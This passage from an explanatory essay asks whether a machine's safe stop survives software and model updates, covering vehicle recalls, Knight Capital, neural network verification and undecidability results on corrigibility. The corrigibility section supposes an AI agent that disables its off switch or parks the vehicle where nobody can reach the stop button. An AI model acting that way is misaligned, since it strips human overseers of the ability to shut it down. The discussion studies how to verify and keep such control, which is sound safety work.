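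*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025), Volvo's first filing on the fault with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives the conditions that triggered it. The driver had to coast downhill for at least 1 minute 40 seconds in a mode that slows the car through its electric motor, without touching the brake pedal and with little or no use of the accelerator. The brakes could then fail completely when the driver pressed the pedal. At 50 kilometres per hour a car covers almost 1.4 kilometres in that time, so an ordinary brake test would be too short to reveal the fault.

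Volvo received its first report on 13 May, reproduced the fault on 11 June and decided the next day to warn owners. It began sending out corrected version 3.6.4 later in June. In its amended filing with NHTSA, it reduced the number of affected US cars from 14,014 to 11,469 and reported three accidents, none with injuries. Volvo Car USA's *Recall R10329 BCM2 Software* (2025) adds 1,986 cars in Canada and shows that cars from the 2020 to 2024 model years were affected only if they had a replacement brake control module. An older car with its original module would presumably have passed a test even with the faulty version installed.

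About 1,000 cars still lacked the correction on 15 July, when NHTSA urged their owners to install it and to turn off the two driving modes that could trigger the fault. By the end of April 2026, 82 cars still lacked the correction, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V392* (2026). Volvo has also replaced the original camera fix with version 5.0.5, and cars that received the first fix also need the new one.

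### A communications update that cut drive power

In October 2025, some Jeep Wrangler plug-in hybrids lost drive power on the road after a wireless update to the telematics box, which connects the vehicle to outside networks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), filed by Jeep's American manufacturer, FCA US, covers 24,238 vehicles. Incomplete communication between the telematics box and the hybrid control processor, which the trade publication WardsAuto describes as the vehicle's central computer, could make the processor reset, cutting drive power without warning.

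By 14 October NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints. FCA US knew of no accidents or injuries. It prevented further power losses by changing what it called a "backend policy", apparently a setting on its servers, while it worked on a permanent remedy. According to FCA US's *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025), the company also stopped sales of the affected vehicles.

Losing drive power is different from losing the brakes, but it can still prevent a safe stop, because a car without power may not reach the hard shoulder. Installing updates only while a vehicle is parked does not always prevent this failure, since in the Jeep case the loss of power came later, on the road.

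### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The US broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. Its own router program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. To reach a safe state, a trading program only has to stop sending orders. On 1 August 2012, Knight took 45 minutes to reach that state and lost more than $460 million.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter stopped this code once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old code. After the move, the counter no longer stopped the old code when an order was filled.

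In July 2012 Knight installed new code in stages over several days to prepare for a new stock exchange programme. The new code was meant to replace old code, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched the old code on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. Installing in stages gave little useful warning because the exchange's programme didn't start until 1 August. When the market opened that morning, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag started the old code, which kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. Knight made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

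Nothing stopped the router automatically. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. Senior staff saw the positions growing in the account on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight knew how to build automatic shutdowns, because it had them for some strategies in one trading group.

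The staff then made the problem worse with a rollback. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, but orders kept arriving with the flag set, so the old code caused the fault on all eight servers. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. It paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC (2013).

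### How common is this?

Cases like these cannot show how often updates break stops, because regulators hear only about faults that someone noticed and don't count the updates that caused no trouble. A fault like Volvo's can also go unnoticed for months in a flat region, where drivers don't coast downhill for a minute and a half. The ratio of the 11,469 cars in Volvo's brake recall to the 413,151 in the camera recall, 2.8%, is not a reliable failure rate, because the two recalls cover different model years and most drivers of affected cars may never have met the conditions for the fault.

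Manufacturers also write these filings within days, and the details can change. Volvo's two filings differ on the number of cars and on whether the coasting had to last 100 seconds or 90. None of the three companies blamed a neural network, so the cases offer no direct evidence about retraining.

### Finding what an update affects

Before releasing an update, the maker can go through everything the stop depends on. For the warehouse vehicle, the list might look like this:

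| What the stop depends on | What to check after an update |
|---|---|
| Processor time and memory for the monitor | The slowest check under full load still finishes within 0.1 seconds |
| Prompt messages | The brakes still engage within 0.1 seconds of the command |
| Unchanged meaning of sensor data | The scanner still detects a thin test rod at 1.6 metres |
| The operating range | Speed, load, floor and slope stay within the limits used in the proof |
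| The machine's response | A fully loaded vehicle still slows by at least 2 metres per second squared |
| Correct safety software | The monitor and backup are identical to the verified copies, or have new evidence of their own |
| Matching versions | Every component runs a version that the maker tested with the others |
| A usable previous version | A test vehicle still stops correctly after a rollback |

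Change-impact analysis is the systematic way to work through such a list. In the FAA's version, engineers trace a change from the requirements through the design and code to the tests, to find out which tests to repeat. They then examine the remaining margins of memory and processor time, the flow of data and control between components, and the load on the data bus (the wiring that components share). They also look for changes in limits, filters and error handling, and in the tools that translate source code for the processor, since a new version of such a tool can alter the resulting program even when the source code is unchanged.

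The analysis determines whether a change is minor or major, and the FAA does not let engineers decide this by counting lines of code. Changing a control setting within a range that the original tests covered may be minor. By the same reasoning, lowering the warehouse vehicle's top speed to 1.5 metres per second would probably be minor, while raising it to 2.5 would be major, although each changes only one number. The order dates from 2003, but the FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) also covers the method, and the FAA lists that document as active.

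Retraining makes the tracing much harder, because engineers have to treat the whole network as changed. They can still analyse how it interacts with the rest of the system, such as how much processor time it takes and which components use its output. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes change-impact analysis in its procedure for updating cars already on the road. The paper applies its approach to a driving system from the British company Wayve that relies on end-to-end learning. After the analysis, engineers revise the assurance case, the structured argument that the car is safe. Such a case may have more than 150 parts, so keeping it current through frequent updates would be a lot of work.

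### Contracts between components

Engineers can make part of this analysis automatic by writing an assume-guarantee contract for each component. The contract states what the component assumes about its surroundings, A, and what it guarantees as long as A holds, G. For the warehouse vehicle's brakes, a simplified contract might be:

- A: the speed is at most 2 metres per second, the load is at most a tonne, and the floor is dry and level.
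- G: the vehicle stops within 1.2 metres of the command.

The components fit together if the guarantees of some cover the assumptions of the others. Here the speed controller guarantees that v ≤ 2, which is what the brakes assume. A new version of a component can replace the old one without a new proof for the whole vehicle if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

A_old ⇒ A_new, and, whenever A_old holds, G_new ⇒ G_old.

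The faster speed controller fails this test because v ≤ 2.5 does not imply v ≤ 2. A computer can detect the conflict before any vehicle receives the update. The maker has to drop the higher speed or change something else. At the higher speed, with a scanner range of 1.6 metres and the monitor's allowance for a last burst of acceleration, the brakes would have to slow the vehicle by a little over 3.1 metres per second squared, which might throw the load off.

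A contract covers only what somebody thought to write down. Before October 2025, few engineers would have listed "the telematics box does not make the hybrid processor reset" among the assumptions of a safe stop. Someone also has to show that each new version keeps its guarantee. Volvo's version 3.5.14 broke a sound guarantee, stated in the company's amended filing, that hydraulic braking "should be available at any time".

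### Installing an update and undoing it

If the monitor is isolated, with its own processor, memory and wiring to the brakes, a larger network cannot delay it, so engineers can skip the checks for delays when they update only the network. Isolation does not help if the system moves faster or carries a heavier load after the update.

A digital signature lets the vehicle confirm that an update came from the maker unaltered, but not that the software works properly. The faulty Volvo and Jeep updates were genuine releases. The release should also include a list of software versions and hardware part numbers that the maker has tested together, and the vehicle should not move if its own don't match. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V791* (2025), Volvo Trucks, a separate company from the carmaker, attributed a defect to releasing vehicles without checking that the software matched the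 hardware. A brake warning appeared, but the driver could clear it. At Knight, an automatic comparison of versions could have found the eighth server before the market opened.

The warehouse vehicle should install updates only in a safe state, which means standing still with its brakes on and its load lowered, away from any fire exit. If the motor drives restarted to load new firmware while the vehicle was moving, they could not slow it smoothly, and it would have only its spring-loaded brakes. Power may also fail halfway through an installation, so a common solution is to write the new version into spare memory while the old one stays intact, then switch over in a single step at the next start. The vehicle can then test its brakes at low speed before it returns to work.

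A rollback needs as much testing as an update, because it can create a combination that nobody has tried. Suppose the maker fits longer-range scanners and a new monitor that brakes at a greater distance, so that the vehicle can travel safely at 2.5 metres per second. A month later, the maker finds an unrelated bug in the new monitor and restores the old one, but leaves the speed setting unchanged. The vehicle now travels at 2.5 metres per second with a monitor that doesn't brake until an obstacle is 1.6 metres away. A rollback should therefore restore software, settings and stored data together.

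Many devices refuse older software so that an attacker can't reinstall a version with a known weakness. This also prevents the maker from undoing an update by reinstalling the previous version. The maker can instead sign the old program again under a new version number, if it has prepared and tested that release beforehand.

Even a well-tested rollback takes time to reach every vehicle, so the maker also needs a rule for what the fleet does in the meantime. Knight's staff searched for the fault while the router was still trading. In a warehouse, the supervisor should stop the vehicles, or at least slow them to a speed at which the stop still works, before looking for the cause.

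## Can a proof about a learned component survive retraining?

So far, the warehouse vehicle's network has played no part in stopping the vehicle, but some stops need a network. The laser scanner sweeps a flat plane near the floor, so it can miss a worker leaning out from a shelf. Suppose the maker adds a camera and a network that computes a "stop score" from each picture, and the vehicle brakes whenever the score is zero or more. If the network gives a picture of the leaning worker a negative score, the vehicle drives on. Guarding an unverified controller with a Simplex monitor does not help if the monitor gets its obstacle positions from the same network.

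Any proof about this detector applies to one particular list of parameters. Retraining changes nearly all of them, so the proof does not cover the network that vehicles run after an update.

### Covering every input

A specification for a network consists of a region of inputs and a condition that the output must meet everywhere in that region. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each takes five numbers as input, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft. One specification covers every case in which the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and forbids the advice "clear of conflict".

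A toy version of the person detector shows how a proof works. Its only input, x, is the person's sideways position in the picture, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. It computes

s = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Most of the networks in this field are built from units of this kind. The specification is that s ≥ 0 for every x between −1 and 1.

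The quickest method is to pass intervals through the network instead of single numbers. Each ReLU term lies between 0 and 1, so s is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is correct but too loose to show whether s can be negative, because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent when in fact they can never both be 1.

Branch and bound recovers the lost precision by splitting the problem into cases. If x is zero or more, the second term is 0 and s is at least 0.5. If x is negative, the first term is 0 and s is again at least 0.5. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete. In a larger network, the verifier splits a case, recalculates the bounds and splits again if they are still too loose. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) calls a ReLU unit "stable" if the interval entering it does not cross zero.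 Only unstable units need splitting. With n of them there may be 2ⁿ cases, which would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ if all 300 units of an ACAS Xu network were unstable. Good verifiers need far fewer because they settle most cases before splitting every unstable unit.

No known method avoids this growth for every network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems that show why. Each is built from a 3-SAT formula, a logic puzzle in which the task is to decide whether some choice of yes-or-no values satisfies a list of clauses. A puzzle with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with c + 2v ReLU units, which violates its specification exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle. 3-SAT is NP-complete,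 so a fast method for it would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that look intractable. A complete verifier does eventually finish on a network of this kind, but nobody can guarantee that for programs in general.

### What the tools can prove in 2026

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition, often with less than two minutes for each task. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of its results:

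| What the specification requires | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct turn advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| A simulated machine stays inside a safe set of states | 1,000 to 4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| An object's label survives a tiny camera movement | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| A photograph's label survives slight changes to its pixels | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
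| A traffic sign's label survives slight changes to its pixels | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard its specifications are to prove. The tool proved every specification for the largest network, while no tool proved any for the much smaller traffic-sign networks. Those networks round their internal values to plus or minus one, and most of their specifications were false.

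The verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one did so 94 times. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, had no such errors. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Such a proof would suit a safety case much better than a "yes" alone.

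### From one output to a whole stop

A braking network can meet its specification at every instant and still stop the vehicle too late, so engineers also analyse the network and the machine together, using the same reachability analysis that earlier found the recoverable states. They might start with a block of states in which the vehicle is 5 to 6 metres from a rack and moving towards it at 1.9 to 2 metres per second. A verifier calculates that the network brakes at between 1 and 1.5 metres per second squared for every state in this block. After 0.1 seconds, the vehicle must then be between 4.80 and 5.82 metres from the rack and moving at 1.75 to 1.9 metres per second. The engineers repeat the calculation from this new block until the speed reaches zero, and check that no block touches the rack.

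Each block must contain every combination of its distances and speeds, including some that cannot occur together, so the blocks tend to grow. Using more complex shapes than boxes slows the growth. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have used this approach to verify a learned controller for a car's emergency braking. In the competition's version of the whole-loop problem, the machine's equations are built into the network, and the machines have two to six state variables.

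All of these controllers take distances and speeds as inputs. The warehouse vehicle's detector takes a picture.

### There is no formula for a person

Zheng and colleagues point out that safety requirements concern objects and their relations in space, while the network receives pixels. "The other aircraft is between 1 and 2 kilometres away" can be stated as a range on a single distance input, but "a person is in the picture" is not a range on any pixel or on any combination of pixels that anyone can write down. People stand, crouch, carry boxes and are half hidden by pallets. If an engineer could write an exact test for whether a picture contains a person, the vehicle could run that test instead of a network.

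Researchers therefore prove a substitute property that they can write down. The most common one is that the network gives the same answer for a photograph it already classifies correctly when every pixel changes by a small amount, often 1 or 2 steps on a brightness scale of 255. One of the competition's problem sets applies this to a reduced version of YOLO, a well-known object detector, and requires at least one of its boxes to still find the same object after the change. Such a proof is useful because it rules out mistakes caused by faint noise. But a worker who moves an arm by a few centimetres changes many pixels by far more than two steps, and the proof does not cover the new picture.

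Other substitutes are closer to the physical world. The camera-movement specifications in the table cover every picture that a camera could take while moving by no more than about a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree. At 2 metres per second, the warehouse vehicle travels a hundredth of a millimetre in 5 millionths of a second. Another problem set in the competition uses a second network to generate pictures of a vehicle on the road ahead from five numbers: its distance, and four that vary the surroundings. The specification requires the first network's estimate of the distance to match the distance fed to the generator. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of these 21 specifications and refuted 12. The input region has a physical meaning, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. If a generator never produces pictures of crouching workers, the proof doesn't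 cover them.

Zheng and colleagues suggest giving perception an assume-guarantee contract like the one for the brakes, but with statistical error bounds. They would reserve exact proofs for the parts that use perception's output. But the statistical bound comes from data gathered under particular conditions, so it may fail in a warehouse with different lighting.

### Running the proof again

The simplest way to deal with retraining is to repeat the proof for each new version, which is practical for small networks. The competition allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu tasks, or six hours in total, and three tools solved them all. A maker who releases an update every few weeks can easily run a set of proofs like this overnight.

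Image networks are harder to verify. For a proposed set of test problems, one researcher ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on six classifiers with 10,000 pictures each, and 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks had no answer after 1,000 seconds. Those tasks alone would take one machine 35 days. He had trained the networks specifically to make proofs easier. One of them labelled 83.5% of small colour pictures correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 66.0% that the label would stay the same after a change of two brightness steps.

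A proof can fail because the verifier finds a counterexample or because it runs out of time. A counterexample gives the maker a specific input to investigate before release. After a timeout, the new version may still be as good as the old one, and the maker has to decide whether to release it without a proof.

### Reusing the old proof

Branch-and-bound verifiers do much of their work finding a set of cases fine enough for a proof. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, save that set and try it on the updated network. The verifier recalculates every bound with the new parameters, so an outdated case slows the verifier but cannot produce a false proof. In their example, a network with four ReLU units needs nine bound calculations. A slightly altered version also needs nine from scratch, but only three if the verifier starts from the old cases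 and leaves out the splits that helped little.

Their tool was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting afresh across a range of image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu. In the best case, it cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. However, the updates in these tests were mild. Ugare and colleagues rounded the parameters to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, as makers do to fit a network onto a cheaper chip. For one classifier of handwritten digits, the tool was 4.4 times as fast after 16-bit rounding but only 2.0 times as fast after the coarser 8-bit rounding. A month's retraining on new recordings may well change the parameters more than either kind of rounding. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) warns that even small changes can alter the problem by switching units on or off, and that little may be reusable if the network's structure changes.

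Another method stores a "template", a box of values at a middle layer from which the remaining layers are certain to give a correct output. If the values in a later verification problem fall inside the box, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. If retraining changed only the layers before the box, the template would still hold, and the verifier would only have to show that the changed layers produce values inside it. But ordinary retraining changes all the layers. Even when the network is fixed, the gains can be small. Das and colleagues found that templates sometimes slowed verification, and their method of choosing when to use them was 1.13 times as fast as the earlier method.

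The verifier can also compare the two versions directly. If the old detector's score was at least 0.3 throughout a region and the new score differs from it by at most 0.2 there, the new score is at least 0.1 in that region. *Reference-Tail Trust* (2026) lists this "differential verification" among the current ways to check an update and notes that it works for any fixed pair of networks. The comparison still has to be rerun after every retraining.

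### Changing the machine and its proof together

A proof about a stop also depends on the equations that describe the machine, and these change. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) introduced "verification-preserving model updates" to handle such changes. Each update takes a model of the machine, its control program and a proof that the two are safe together. It returns a new model and program with a new proof, which a theorem prover checks.

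The simplest update sets the value of a parameter. Suppose the proof shows that the warehouse vehicle avoids a rack as long as its distance exceeds v²/(2a), for any braking deceleration a. If heavier loads reduce a from 2 to 1.5 metres per second squared, the update substitutes 1.5 for a in the equations, the control program and the proof at once. Assuming no delays, the program then starts braking 1.33 metres from the rack instead of 1 metre. Other updates in Fulton and Platzer's library add a disturbance to the equations and widen the safety margin to match, or turn a stationary obstacle into a moving one.

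The engineers can prepare several models in advance, for example one for a dry floor and one for a wet floor on which a is only 1. At first the vehicle takes only actions that are safe under both models, so it allows 2 metres for braking. If its measured motion contradicts the wet-floor model, it discards that model and can drive closer. Fulton and Platzer prove that such a system stays safe if the true model is in the set. Neither model here covers spilled oil that halves the braking again. The theorem also assumes that the true model doesn't change, so braking well on a dry stretch is no evidence about a wet patch around the corner.

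The method was tested on a simulated cruise control whose acceleration differed from the commanded value by an unknown factor. Over 1,000 training runs, it had no safety violations and avoided 204 more crashes than an earlier method that assumed a single model. As with Simplex, the proof still holds after the learning system is retrained. But the proof assumes the obstacle's position is known, and the warehouse vehicle may get that position from the camera network.

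### Proving a region of parameters in advance

An engineer can try to prove a property for every list of parameters within a certain distance of the original. If the proof succeeds, retraining that keeps the parameters within that distance needs no new proof.

Suppose the last layer of the person detector computes

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b,

where x₁ measures how closely an object resembles a person and x₂ how near it is, both between 0 and 1. The parameters are w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.5 and b = −0.4, and the danger region is x₁ ≥ 0.6 and x₂ ≥ 0.2. The score is lowest in the corner where x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, where it is 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3. The vehicle brakes at zero or above, so the margin is 0.3.

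If retraining moves no parameter by more than δ, the score falls by at most

δx₁ + δx₂ + δ ≤ 3δ.

With δ = 0.05, the score falls by at most 0.15 and stays at 0.15 or higher, so the proof holds for every such update. With δ = 0.12, the bound on the fall is 0.36, which exceeds the margin, so the proof no longer holds.

The behaviour is still right, though. The bound of 3δ assumes that x₁ and x₂ are both 1, where the original score was a comfortable 1.1. In the weak corner the score can fall by only 0.6δ + 0.2δ + δ = 1.8δ, or 0.216, which leaves 0.084. A more careful proof would therefore allow changes of up to 0.167. Many larger updates would also be harmless. For example, raising w₁ by 0.5 only makes the vehicle brake more readily. Ugare and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for changes to a network's last layer, in which the permitted change is the margin divided by a measure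 of how large the layer's inputs can be.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, search for such regions automatically in networks with several layers. They give each parameter its own interval, so that the region T is a box, and pass these intervals through the network to obtain an upper bound E(T) on its average error anywhere in the box. This takes at most about four times as long as running the network normally. They then look for a large box by adjusting its edges to increase

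size(T) + λ(m − E(T)),

where m is the largest acceptable error and λ is a penalty that the algorithm also adjusts, to push the error bound back below m. A final calculation certifies the box. After that the maker can retrain with any data and any algorithm. If training moves a parameter out of its interval, the method sets it back to the nearest edge. For a series of tasks, the parameters have to stay inside the boxes for all the earlier ones.

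In one experiment, a small network learned the ten handwritten digits two at a time. Its accuracy was competitive with methods that offer no guarantee, and each certificate guaranteed a minimum accuracy on earlier digits. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also certified updates to systems built on large pretrained models, including a hate speech detector, with guarantees high enough to be useful. In those cases they retrained only the final layer. For the warehouse vehicle, this would mean retraining w₁, w₂ and b but freezing the layers that compute x₁ and x₂. If the maker retrained those layers too, an object that used to give x₁ = 0.6 might give 0.3, and the small proof above would no longer apply to it.

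The larger weakness for a stop is that the certificate concerns average accuracy, which can stay high even if the detector misses everyone lying on the floor. The average is also estimated from a sample, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues apply a standard correction, Hoeffding's inequality, which subtracts another 1.5 percentage points with 10,000 test pictures and 99% confidence. The maker could certify a separate minimum accuracy for pictures of people lying down, but this would still be an average and would require enough of those pictures.

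### Room to learn

A box that contains only the current parameters is easy to certify but forbids all learning. Widening the box soon makes the bounds too loose, especially in deep networks. If each of ten successive layers multiplies a signal by a number between 0.9 and 1.1, a signal that starts at 1 may end between 0.35 and 2.59. Uncertainty in an early layer passes through all the later ones, so the search gives early layers very narrow intervals. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that in a deep enough network the early layers may be effectively frozen.

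In their experiments, the search kept finding larger boxes, but the ones that left the most room for the next task appeared early on. Later the boxes grew mainly because the search widened the intervals of parameters that hardly mattered, while the most important parameters stayed almost fixed. With an ordinary box, the digit network reached only 20% accuracy on its second pair of digits. When the researchers used a little data from that pair to decide which parameters to leave free, average accuracy rose to 73%, although it varied widely between runs. Knowing roughly what the next update is for can therefore help a maker certify a far better region.

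Adding requirements shrinks the region. A detector that always gives a score of 5 never misses a person, but its vehicle never moves. Suppose the maker also requires a negative score in an empty aisle, where x₁ and x₂ are at most 0.2. The highest score there is −0.1 before retraining, and it can rise by up to 1.4δ. The parameters may still fall by 0.167, but they may rise by less than 0.071.

Developers can keep a very large model's updates within a region without proving much about how the model behaves there. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) keeps a language model's updates within a radius chosen before training. A third party can check this mechanically, and the paper reports such a check for about 24 billion parameters. It describes the result as a fixed reference point for a new evaluation and "not a substitute for one", because nobody has shown that the model behaves acceptably throughout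 the region.

For the warehouse vehicle, a certified region would work best as a quick way to handle small updates. If the retrained detector stays inside the region, the maker can rely on the existing proof. Otherwise, the maker has to attempt a new one, as the most important updates will often require. For example, if the detector misses workers in a new kind of reflective clothing, its parameters may have to change a lot to correct the problem, and keeping them inside the old region could prevent the repair.

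## Does undecidability make the requirement impossible to verify?

A verifier for ReLU networks always finishes eventually, although it may take far too long. No such verifier can exist for programs in general. In the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing showed that some yes-or-no questions about programs are undecidable, meaning that no single method answers them correctly in every case. The best known is the halting problem. If it made verifying a stop impossible, a law could not sensibly require a maker to show that its vehicle remains haltable after an update.

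### The program that does the opposite

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually finish or run for ever. Running the program gives an answer only if it finishes, because a program still running after a week might finish the next day or never.

Strachey (1965) published a proof a few lines long in a letter to a computing journal. Turing had once explained the proof to him in a railway carriage, but he had forgotten the details. Suppose someone has written a checker, T, that correctly reports whether any given program finishes. A programmer could then write a program P with two steps:

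1. Use T to find out whether P finishes.
2. If T reports that P finishes, go back to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

Assume that a checker T can correctly report whether any program finishes. A program can obtain a copy of its own text, so a program P can pass itself to T, then loop forever if T reports that P finishes and stop if T reports that P runs forever. T is wrong about P in both cases, so no such checker can exist.

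Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, extends this to any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a checker could tell whether any control program ever commands more than 2 metres per second. To find out whether some program Q finishes, an engineer could write a control program that keeps the vehicle still while it runs Q, then commands 3 metres per second if Q finishes. The checker's verdict would show whether Q finishes, and no checker can do that for every Q. The theorem does not cover the length of a program's text, which anyone can measure without knowing what the program does.

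*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of argument to show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system would harm people. An undecidability result rules out a checker that is right about every program. It does not show that any particular system is harmful or uncontainable, and many individual programs are easy to check. A checker that sometimes gives no answer is also possible, and the verifiers in the 2026 competition gave no answer when they ran out of time.

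### Stopping a program from outside

Whether a program will finish by itself is a different question from whether something outside can stop it. The warehouse vehicle's control program should keep repeating its control cycle for as long as the computer has power, but the red button still works. Conversely, a program that is certain to finish in ten years may be impossible to stop before then.

An engineer can make any program halt. One way is to run it inside a second program that executes it one step at a time, counts the steps and quits when the count reaches a limit N. The combination halts even if the original program is an endless loop. A timer that cuts the computer's power has the same effect. The engineer needs to know only that the original program cannot interfere with the counter or the timer, for example by resetting the count.

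Rice's theorem does not prevent verification here, because it applies only to properties that some programs have and others lack. If the button cuts the motor power regardless of what the computer is running, the supervisor can stop the vehicle under every program the maker might install. The engineer can establish this from the wiring, without determining which programs allow the vehicle to be stopped. The definition of "haltable" requires this kind of proof because it includes the condition "whatever the rest of the system is doing".

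### An arbitrary agent with unlimited time

AI researchers use the word "corrigibility" for, roughly, a system's acceptance of correction and shutdown. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, defines it for an agent that acts over many steps under human supervision:

- If the human or the agent chooses "off", the system shuts down and stays off.
- The agent never disables, hides or presses the off switch, and no action of its own is expected to weaken human control more than doing nothing would.
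- Every further agent it creates meets the same conditions.
- Within these limits, the agent pursues its task.

Nayebi then considers all pairs of an agent A and an environment E for which

Pr[A in E ever violates corrigibility] > 0,

and proves that no algorithm can decide, for every pair, whether it belongs to this set. The proof resembles the one about speed. For any program Q, Nayebi constructs an agent that idles unless Q finishes and then commits a violation, and places it in an environment where nothing else happens. This agent violates corrigibility exactly when Q finishes, so a method for detecting all such agents would solve the halting problem.

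The theorem assumes that the agent may be any program and may run for an unlimited time. Nayebi has in mind an attacker who has overwritten an agent's values, so the verifier does not know what the program contains. Even then, a long enough simulation will expose any violation that occurs, but no method can establish in every case that a violation will never occur.

The proof also requires an agent that can commit a violation. No update to the vehicle's network can disable a button that has its own wiring. But separate wiring is not enough for corrigibility, because the network could still park the vehicle against a wall so that nobody can reach the button.

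### A limited number of steps

The question becomes decidable if the verifier checks only the first H steps. Nayebi calls a pair safe in this sense if the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero. When each step has a limited number of possible outcomes, a computer can list every possible sequence and check each for a violation. With two outcomes per step and H = 100, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to list in practice.

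Nayebi proposes sampling instead. The verifier simulates the agent many times, adds random noise to the results to protect private data, and passes the agent if the estimated probability of a violation is below a quarter. Nayebi concludes that a computer can decide bounded safety efficiently this way, with a small chance of error.

The test does not decide the question as Nayebi defined it. An agent that commits a violation in one run out of ten would normally pass, although its probability of violation is not zero. Better sampling is unlikely to solve this. Suppose an agent guesses a random answer to a 3-SAT puzzle and disables its off switch if the guess is right. Its probability of violation is zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast, reliable test for zero would also quickly determine whether any 3-SAT puzzle has a solution. If the puzzle has 100 variables and one solution,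 the violation occurs about once in 10³⁰ runs. With enough runs, sampling can separate agents that never commit a violation from those that do so at least half the time, but that is a much weaker result. The bounded question is decidable, but Nayebi has not shown that it can be decided efficiently.

A bounded check also leaves out everything after step H, but a timer can stop the system at that point. If the warehouse vehicle's network runs ten times a second, an eight-hour shift has 288,000 steps. Suppose the timer cuts the power at the end of each shift, and the vehicle restarts with its original software and an empty memory. A proof that covers 288,000 steps from every permitted starting position then covers every shift. If the vehicle instead keeps what it learned during a shift, the next one may begin from a state the proof doesn't cover.

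### Machines built to halt

Nayebi lists three ways to live with undecidability: restricting the kinds of agent, accepting statistical guarantees, and relying on incentives, detection and response. Nayebi considers the first unlikely in practice, but others recommend it. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should stop trying to verify arbitrary finished systems and instead start from a few components with a proven property, combining them only in ways that preserve it. This produces an unlimited number of systems that all have the property. The published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), expands the argument.

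Combining a finite number of steps that always finish gives a process that always finishes, and this applies to an ordinary neural network because each layer performs a fixed number of calculations. The inputs also have a fixed length, so a computer could in principle check the output for every possible input. But even for greyscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, far too many to check. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to add a "judge", a program that examines each output as the network produces it and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default. The safety filters used with Simplex-style controllers are similar. The method works only if someone can write the judge, and nobody can write an exact one for recognising a person in a picture.

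Loops can remove the guarantee that a system finishes. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time until it produces an end marker, which may never come, so developers limit the number of pieces. An AI agent calls the model repeatedly in an outer loop, which needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues propose a counter for the whole system, or an internal parameter that forces the system into one of a few final states after a set number of steps. The system can't leave these states, and there should be few enough of them, perhaps 32, for specialists to examine each one. For the warehouse vehicle, "stationary, brakes on, load lowered" could be one of them.

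The published version also develops a softer method, which gives the system a reason to finish. It subtracts a growing time cost from the reward R(s) for reaching state s:

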